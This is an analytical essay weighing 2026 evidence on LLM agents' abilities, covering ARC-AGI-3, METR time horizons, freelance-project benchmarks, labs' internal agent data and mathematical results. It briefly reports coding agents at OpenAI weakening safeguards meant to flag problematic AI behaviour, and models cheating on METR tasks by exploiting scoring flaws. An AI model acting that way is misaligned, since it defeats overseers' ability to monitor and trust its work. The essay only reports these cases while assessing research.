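The private games only partly solve this problem. ARC Prize gave them rules that overlap little with those of the public games, so memorizing the public games would not have been enough. However, practice on thousands of similar games could teach a model useful habits, such as treating a pattern in the corner as a target. It would still have to discover the rules of each new game, but its score would be weaker evidence of how it copes with an unfamiliar kind of task, because the type of game would be familiar.

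The semi-private games could also have leaked. ARC Prize forbids companies from keeping them and checks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games. That comparison is hard to interpret because ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its paper but as harder in its current testing policy.

Results from other models are inconclusive. Google's and Anthropic's best models passed 97% within ten weeks of Astra's release, which might mean that general ability had crossed some threshold or that all three companies had trained on similar games. Smaller models did much worse. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash shows the same pattern, with 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. These models' ability to solve the grid puzzles does not carry over to the games. We would expect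 this if Chollet's suspicion about the older tests is correct, although the smaller models may also have played in a less helpful harness.

Commercial games offer another check, because neither AI companies nor ARC Prize designed them. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. But people have written at length about the first Slay the Spire, so the training data probably covered much of what the model needed.

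Like the models, the human testers had a lot of relevant background. ARC Prize did not select them for experience with puzzles, but most adults in San Francisco have played video games. The test measures how quickly people and models learn a new game, but not how much preparation they needed beforehand. The comparison between a child's experience and a model's training data is about that preparation, so a critic can accept Astra's score and still say that LLMs need too much data.

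### Small and predictable worlds

ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. They have fixed goals, and completing a level is a clear sign of progress. A player who makes a mistake can usually undo it or restart the level. LeCun could say that these are ideal conditions for LLMs, since he has conceded that they do well on predictable sequences. The teenager in his example, who is learning to drive, has to cope with other drivers, bad weather and errors that can't be undone.

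The games are also short. Astra had to learn the rules of one game and use them for the rest of that game, which is much easier than improving at a job over several months. The test supports the claim that LLMs can learn in context from little experience, at least in small environments with clear feedback, but it provides almost no evidence about continual learning.

ARC Prize similarly calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Before the score came out, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that "if ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI". He added that we could be confident we didn't have AGI as long as nobody had solved the benchmark, an argument that Astra's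 result has now removed.

ARC Prize's April paper described LLM reasoning as limited to areas where the base model has plenty of knowledge and training provides exact feedback, and said human reasoning has no such limit. If OpenAI did not train Astra on similar games, Astra's result is strong evidence against that description. If it did, the description could still be right, because the games would be one more area that a company paid to cover. The disagreement therefore depends largely on training data that OpenAI has not disclosed.

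### Learning by changing weights, and learning from notes

StochasticGoose, a small non-LLM network from the research group Tufa Labs, won a preview competition for these games in 2025. It learned by changing its weights during play, using reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), it scored 12.58% on three hidden games and took 255,964 actions. On one game, it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned where clicking had an effect.

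That was learning from experience in roughly Sutton's sense, and it was very inefficient. StochasticGoose was tiny and started with no knowledge of the world, so this isn't a fair test of his approach, but it does show how much a pretrained model gains from what it already knows. By June 2026 Tufa Labs had switched to an LLM, and its new entry, The Duck, won the first milestone prize in the main competition on Kaggle. The Duck runs the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and plays by writing Python code. According to ARC Prize, the team found that the model played better when it improvised than when it used tools the team had designed by hand. The second- and third-placed entries also used an open LLM, Gemma-4-31B.

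In another experiment, the software company Agno tested whether one model's notes can help another by giving several models manuals that GPT-5.6 Sol had written about the public games. Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade* lists a score of 96.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash with the manuals, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had reached 50.1% when its run stopped. The published scoreboard has no runs by these two models without the manuals, so we can't tell from it how much the manuals helped. Gemini's score does show that a fairly cheap model can play very well with a manual written by another model, at least when the rules are simple enough to put into words. The experiment can't measure how fast Gemini learns, because the manuals gave it the rules.

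## How long a task agents can finish: the time-horizon benchmarks

METR's tests are a better check than ARC-AGI-3 on the claim that LLM agents fail at long tasks. They include software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, while people spend a median of seven minutes on an ARC-AGI-3 game. METR's main result is a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026.

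### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They must first pass a test task in their field, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). They get the same instructions as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

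Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). If three people finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes and a fourth gives up, METR ignores the fourth attempt and takes the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60 minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

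Next, METR runs the model on each task six times, in a harness that gives it tools. A program scores only the final result of each run, so errors that the model fixes along the way don't count against it.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is a task's human time and p is the model's chance of success, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It falls by β each time the task doubles in length, and α reflects the model's overall ability. The chance of success is 50% when log₂ t = α/β, so that value of t is the 50% horizon.

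For example, take a model with a horizon of two hours and β = 0.69. Each doubling in length then halves the odds.

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 80% horizon is half an hour, a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller β would make the curve flatter and the two horizons further apart.

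A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Stringing short tasks together doesn't make a long one. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work is easy to divide among many people. Adding up 10,000 numbers wouldn't count as a long task either, although it takes more steps than most tasks that do. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

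### From one hour to 27

METR's first paper, in March 2025, estimated time horizons from 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the set to 228 tasks and increased those of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different testing software, which made only a small difference. The estimates for some models changed a lot.

| Model | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks | 95% interval, new tasks |
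| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones, so the trend since 2023 became steeper. Since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days with the new tasks and 165 with the old ones. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days. The two versions broadly agree, but this is weak confirmation because, as Zhao points out, they share 155 tasks.

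In February, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought that was much too low, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

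Kinniment and colleagues therefore tested models on harder tasks in November. On those with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. Cotra's original forecast was close, although she made it with the old tasks in mind. This growth is no faster than the 89-day doubling time METR had estimated in January, so it isn't evidence of a further acceleration. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update also included more open-ended work, and that models did worse where this work required judgment.

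### Success four times out of five

An agent that fails half the time can be useful if someone can easily check its work. When checking is hard, the 80% horizon is more relevant, and it has been much shorter than the 50% horizon.

The 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes in METR's first paper. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August 2025, only five minutes longer than the previous best, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, before the correction, was an hour and three minutes. Over roughly a year, the record 50% horizon grew about fifteenfold, from 59 minutes to 14.5 hours, while the 80% horizon grew only about fourfold. METR describes the two trends as very similar, but these figures fit the critics' complaint about reliability better. However, they come from only three models and two sets of tasks, which is not enough to establish a separate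 trend.

The 80% figures are also less reliable than the 50% ones. METR reads both from a single curve with only two adjustable numbers, so progress on long tasks can *lower* the 80% horizon, as METR (2026) warned in a January note on the method's limitations. Suppose a new model does as well as its predecessor on half-hour tasks but far better on day-long ones. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter and can cross 80% at a shorter task, although the model hasn't got worse at anything. The estimates also change when METR revises its analysis. By March 2026 it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes on the original tasks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), up from 15.

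These ratios allow a rough estimate of the 80% horizon for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. It is nearly seven hours if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about two hours if the ratio is closer to the one for Opus 4.6. Either estimate means that the best public models can't yet do a full day's software task with 80% reliability.

### What the growth means for compounding errors

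Fatal errors have become much rarer for a given amount of work, whichever curve best describes how success falls with task length. In March 2025, they ended half of all attempts within the first hour of work, measured by how long a human would take. If that rate still applied and was constant throughout a task, a model would finish a 27-hour task about once in 134 million attempts. The best public models now finish about half of such tasks without being given the steps.

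These models still produce text one token at a time, without the major redesign that LeCun thought necessary. Agents still usually fail at tasks beyond a certain length, but that length has grown 27-fold in under two years. It is hard to call this a dead end for software tasks that take up to a day, and the claim that language models cannot do such tasks is false.

Agents still fail at half of the 27-hour tasks, so the trend doesn't show that they can do such tasks dependably. Trying again often won't help, whether the model is GPT-5 or another. Across the 26 models that Nguyen and Fithian analyzed, a model's repeated runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates on METR's curve, the figure would have been only about 60%. This consistency helps users who have learned which tasks a model can handle, because it succeeds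 at those far more than 50% of the time, but it doesn't help users with an unfamiliar task.

The trend also doesn't show whether long tasks are affordable. METR checks that a model had a large enough token budget, but the time horizon doesn't account for what the agent spent.

If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in nine or ten months and a working year (2,000 hours) in a little under two years. We can't tell from the data whether they will. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data, and they match the past almost equally well but disagree strongly about the future. METR says that an exponential fits the models of 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it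 has seen no slowdown, and without one any estimate of the ceiling would be close to arbitrary. That is a fair reason to leave out such a curve, but its absence is not evidence against a ceiling.

### Is human time a good ruler?

The whole method depends on tasks that take people longer also being harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks for AI, based on which models could do it. They then replaced log₂ t in METR's formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), that all the models share:

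ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t).

If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line. It is close to straight over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes it is nearly flat. For an AI agent, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes three. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. To check that the extra flexibility wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on families of tasks they had left out of the fit. Their version did better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used.

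The correction matters most for models with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which include GPT-4o. Some of their corrected horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The correction matters much less for models from 2025 and 2026, whose 50% horizons lie above the flat stretch. If anything, it makes recent progress look better, because these newer models had to improve more for each doubling of their horizon.

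The flat stretch is a bigger problem for the 80% horizons, and those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 both fall inside it. If a model succeeds on about 80% of tasks throughout that range, a tiny change in its results can move its 80% horizon from three minutes to 30. This could partly explain the slow growth in 80% horizons in 2025.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated an ability score for each model without using task times, and after rescaling, the scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of the models' ability even where its hours are misleading. Extending the chart is riskier. The longest tasks in the old set take people about 30 hours, and difficulty may not rise in the same way beyond that. If it levelled off again between, say, 50 and 200 hours, horizons would shoot up without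 much improvement in the models. A steep rise in difficulty would slow the growth of horizons even if the models improved a lot.

The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain as well. METR treats each estimate as exact, even if it rests on two or three successful attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and the 95% intervals around the horizons became 14% wider. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

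Leaving out people's failed attempts lowers the time-horizon estimates. If three out of four professionals give up on a task, the time of the one who finished understates how hard it was. When ErnestScribbler took such failures into account, horizons rose by 28–47%.

These errors greatly affect estimates of what today's agents can do, but they affect the projected trend much less. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. This holds only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. It might not be, because ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks. Their times would then make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the real growth would be faster than METR's estimate. METR has not published the data needed to check this.

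### Too few long tasks

*Time Horizon 1.1* includes 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The results for the best models of early 2026 depended on these long tasks, and the intervals around those results were wide. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* noted that the first interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and argued that there wasn't enough data for a reliable conclusion.

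For that one model, the commenter was right. But a trend through many models can be estimated more precisely than any single point on it, and another commenter replied that several other curves also give an exponential trend. The tasks added in Time Horizon 1.1 also lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Models soon became too capable for the new tasks as well, which is why METR set its 16-hour limit in May and needed another set of tasks by November.

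### Clean tasks, cheating and practice

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge work.

METR also rejects that reading. It says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, and that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Kwa and colleagues found in the original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that their performance drops substantially when it judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a two-hour horizon means what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knows the project might need much less time. Timing newcomers makes the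 horizons too long, but METR also ignores failed human attempts, which makes them too short.

Comparisons suggest that time horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its internal work.

A model may also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before it changes a score. When it put together Time Horizon 1.1, it also removed or rewrote tasks that were easy to cheat on. Undetected cheating would still make the measured horizons too long. The risk probably grows with the length of the task, because reviewers have more of the model's work to read.

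The objection about training is harder to answer. In a follow-up for Transformer, the critic argues that the leading labs are aggressively training their models for benchmarks like this one. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which makes the answers harder to memorize, but a company can train on thousands of similar programming tasks without seeing any of METR's. METR also notes that it found similar exponential trends in several fields besides software, though with very different horizons. The critic replies that those results have the same faults, because the labs train for those benchmarks too and many of the human times are guesses by the people who labeled the tasks.

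The critic is right that those other trends are not independent support. A time horizon also has little meaning where the time a task takes people is only weakly related to its difficulty for AI, as is sometimes the case outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human completion time hardly predicted AI success at understanding videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

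The objection that agents have trained on similar work is much weaker when the claim is only about software. If an agent has practiced on thousands of programming tasks and can now finish an unfamiliar one that takes a person a day, it has the ability that LeCun said would be out of reach, regardless of how it got it. But the practice does limit how far we can generalize to other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their effort and a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without such checks.

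## Agents on paid projects and inside AI companies

Most paid work lacks the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. A client describes what they want, often loosely, and a person decides whether the result is good enough. Evidence about such work now comes from a collection of real freelance projects and from AI companies' records of what their own researchers ask agents to do.

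### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed for pay. The projects include animations, architectural plans, product designs, video games, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a person about eleven and a half hours. An agent receives the client's brief and its accompanying files, and has to deliver finished work.

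Three people judge the agent's work, because no program can reliably tell whether an animation is good. They compare it with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. A project that is 90% finished counts as a failure. A second freelancer wouldn't always match the first either, so human-level performance would be below 100%.

The best agent of October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues found that the evaluators' most common complaint was poor quality, such as drawings made of crude shapes. The next most common was incomplete work, such as a video lasting seconds when the client had asked for minutes. Some files were corrupt or unusable. In other projects the parts didn't match, as when a house looked different from one view to the next.

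Few of these failures seem to come from small errors accumulating over many steps. A freelancer would immediately see that the house had changed, so the agent probably couldn't inspect its work well enough or didn't check it.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at 41.3% of the freelance projects, according to Anthropic's announcement. The announcement gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra thus failed at about four out of five projects, even though it had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games.

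Fable's score shows that LLM agents can complete some kinds of long project outside software. But Fable still failed on most of the projects, and few clients would tolerate that from a freelancer. The index also leaves out projects that require discussion with the client, which is how people usually find out what a vague brief means.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's researchers use coding agents all day and can intervene whenever an agent goes wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the agents finish tasks without intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

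Nobody timed a person on these tasks or wrote a test for each one. A September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), describes an earlier version of the measurement. An AI classifier examined the agents' sessions, estimated how long a person would have needed, and looked for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. It has since updated the method, so the September and November figures aren't directly comparable.

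Both estimates can be wrong. If the classifier estimates that a one-hour task would take three hours, an easy success is counted in the two-to-four-hour group. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the success rate in either direction. A plausible analysis with a hidden mistake may look like a success. If a researcher takes a good result and says nothing more, there may be no evidence that the task succeeded.

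Success without intervention is also a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Some interventions presumably rescued a stuck agent, but in others a researcher may have changed their mind about what they wanted.

This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is weak evidence that an agent can work alone for days, because OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction, and agents working without any help still failed at about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October.

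Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. An agent monitoring a training run mostly has to recognize problems. Code that serves models has to work with a lot of existing software, and a mistake in it may show up only under heavy use.

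### Better agents or easier requests?

The success rate can change because the mix of requests changes, even if the agents stay the same. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine requests and 10% of difficult ones. If 26% of requests are routine, they complete 23% overall. If researchers then learn what agents are good at and 72% of requests become routine, the overall rate rises to 46%. That would produce the whole increase OpenAI reported for the two-to-four-hour tasks without any improvement in the models.

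EconoTimes reports that OpenAI gives this warning itself. There is some evidence for such a shift, as OpenAI found that researchers' use of agents to monitor training runs, the work with the 79% success rate, grew notably between January and August. But we don't know how many of the monitoring tasks fell in the two-to-four-hour group.

Researchers might equally have given agents harder work as they came to trust them, in which case the figures understate the improvement. In September OpenAI said researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Customers seem to be doing the same. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. But people can ask for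 a long task without getting it done, and sorting tasks by length already removes part of the effect of harder work. OpenAI could separate improvements in the agents from changes in the requests by rerunning a fixed sample of March's requests with October's models.

Some signs of progress don't depend on the classifier. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. In a survey that posed a hypothetical choice to 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

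Researchers also criticized the agents' research judgment and "AI slop", meaning careless output that someone has to sort through. A success rate doesn't include the time spent sorting, and it can leave out damage the agents do. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. A researcher who checked only whether the assigned task was done might not have noticed.

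The median researcher's agent use in October was worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% from September. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Part of the rise came from more use and part from more expensive models, so it doesn't show whether completed tasks have become more expensive. The cost per completed task, including failed attempts and human checking, would be much better evidence on whether agents are too expensive for long tasks.

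### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

The writer Ramez Naam thinks these internal records discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. He argues that benchmarks favor tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Google published similar data about its own staff with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Naam compared both companies' 80% time horizons with three benchmarks or forecasts.

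| What Naam compares with the internal horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's | Multiple of Google's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated METR horizon of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| The AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimated METR horizon of the leading model on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

He puts the leading model's horizon at 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives about 9 minutes at Google. The two results are strikingly similar, though the companies may have used similar methods and made similar mistakes.

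Only the ratios of 33 and 41 are close to a fair comparison, because they use the same model on both sides. The ratios of 133 and 177 compare the best model available with the performance of whatever models the staff were using. AI 2027 is a scenario that forecasters published in 2025, so the ratios of 111 and 114 show the error in its forecast, not an error in METR's measurements.

### How much of the gap is real?

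Naam gets his benchmark figures by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, into METR horizons, so they aren't METR measurements either. In an addendum, he discusses the objection that this index may be the wrong measure.

The conversion seems to give horizons that are too long. Naam gives 26.7 hours in a comparison at 80% success, but Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, which suggests only about two to seven hours at 80%. The same-model ratios fit that range better, since they imply benchmark horizons of a little over six hours. If the 80% horizon is closer to two hours, benchmark horizons are about 10 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 13 times Google's.

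METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to the code, while OpenAI's classifier may estimate the time for a researcher who already knows it. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix problems in its software. If the classifier does assume an insider, a 12-minute task could take one of METR's testers an hour or more, and much of the gap would disappear. OpenAI could check by timing newcomers on a sample of its internal tasks.

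Another objection is that some requests in the companies' data may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to use a file it has no permission to open. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its tests, but nobody does this for everyday requests.

Even a few impossible requests can greatly shorten a model's 80% horizon. For example, suppose a model completes half of the two-hour tasks that are possible, and its odds of success halve each time task length doubles. If a share q of requests at every length is impossible, the model's overall success rate at each length is (1 − q) times its success rate on the possible tasks.

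| Share of requests that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 120 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10% | 96 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 15% | 84 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 20% | 72 minutes | None |

If 15% of requests are impossible, the 80% horizon falls by three quarters and the 50% horizon by less than a third, although the model is as capable as before. If 20% are impossible, the model can reach 80% only by completing every possible request, so it has no 80% horizon. We don't know what share of real requests is impossible. A person would fail at those requests too, and without a human success rate for comparison, we can't tell how many of the agents' failures show a weakness of the agents.

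The 50% horizon is therefore a better basis for comparison. A METR-style curve fitted to OpenAI's two October figures, treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The longest benchmark horizon, 27 hours, is about 12 times as long. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the internal horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is still fast, though slower than the doubling time of 3.6 months METR found on its own tasks.

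On the same rough curves, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates are very uncertain because the curves extend far below the two-hour tasks in the data, but they are consistent with Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly from June to October. Agents can now do many more long tasks than they could in March, but the length of task they can complete 80% of the time has hardly grown. This could be because some requests are impossible, because agents remain unreliable even on easy work, or both.

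*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test from outside the companies that build models. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. High benchmark scores therefore don't guarantee acceptable work. Naam is right that nobody should read a 27-hour benchmark horizon as 27 hours of a typical employee's work, although his largest ratios exaggerate the difference.

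### Differences between companies

Naam has little data from Anthropic, and some critics suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The rise looks much faster than OpenAI's, but the two companies measured different things.

Anthropic counts Claude as "leading" a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Its measure is the share of all work that Claude led, with longer tasks given more weight, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI instead measures the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without intervention. If a company's staff delegated only the easiest tenth of their work and the agents finished every task without intervention, the company would score 100% on OpenAI's measure and at most about 10%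 on Anthropic's.

Anthropic's scale has a higher level, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out that this level was still at 0%. These figures don't show whether Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI. To find out, both companies would have to apply the same measure to a similar sample of tasks.

Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if agents learn to do every task that someone can specify. He thinks people will do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to put into instructions. OpenAI's September report fits this so far, since very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. But that may only reflect what researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't show that an LLM can't plan a project.

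### People and agents on the same task

An experiment can separate the effect of better models from the effect of different requests, which company records can't do. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to speed up a model fine-tuning script as much as possible.

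People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task was fixed and models were assigned at random, so a change in what people delegate can't explain the difference. This supports the view that at least part of the improvement in OpenAI's records is real.

The pilot used only one task, which suits agents unusually well because they can run the script after every change and see whether it got faster. METR did not include a group working without AI, so 1.8 is the advantage of one model over another, not the total benefit of using an agent. It also measures a person and an agent working together, so a better agent could save the person hours either by doing more of the work alone or by making better suggestions to someone who still directs every step.

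## The record in mathematics

Mathematics gives the clearest test of the claim that LLMs only recombine what people already know. A proof is either valid or not, and a computer can often check it, whereas someone still has to judge whether an agent's office work is good. If a famous question has been open for decades, we can also be fairly sure that the training data didn't contain the answer.

Four results from 2026 matter most. People contributed little to the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May but much to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

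### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, out of n points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 such pairs, a square grid gives almost 2n, and a carefully scaled grid gives a little more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives many more, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

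An internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, for some fixed ε above zero. Lijie Chen used the model, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof, and the paper lists OpenAI as its only author. The Decoder reported in May that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

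Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called OpenAI's result the first produced autonomously by an AI that he found "exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Experts in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* were less impressed by the ideas behind it. The model used existing tools, though apparently no one had applied them to this problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Several experts said a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights.

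The model combined existing tools, as critics would expect, but it used them to answer a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 80 years.

### A map that nothing can undo

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn n numbers into n other numbers using only addition and multiplication. One such map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another undoes it by turning (u, v) into (u − v², v). The Jacobian determinant describes how much a map stretches space near each point, and for the first map it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

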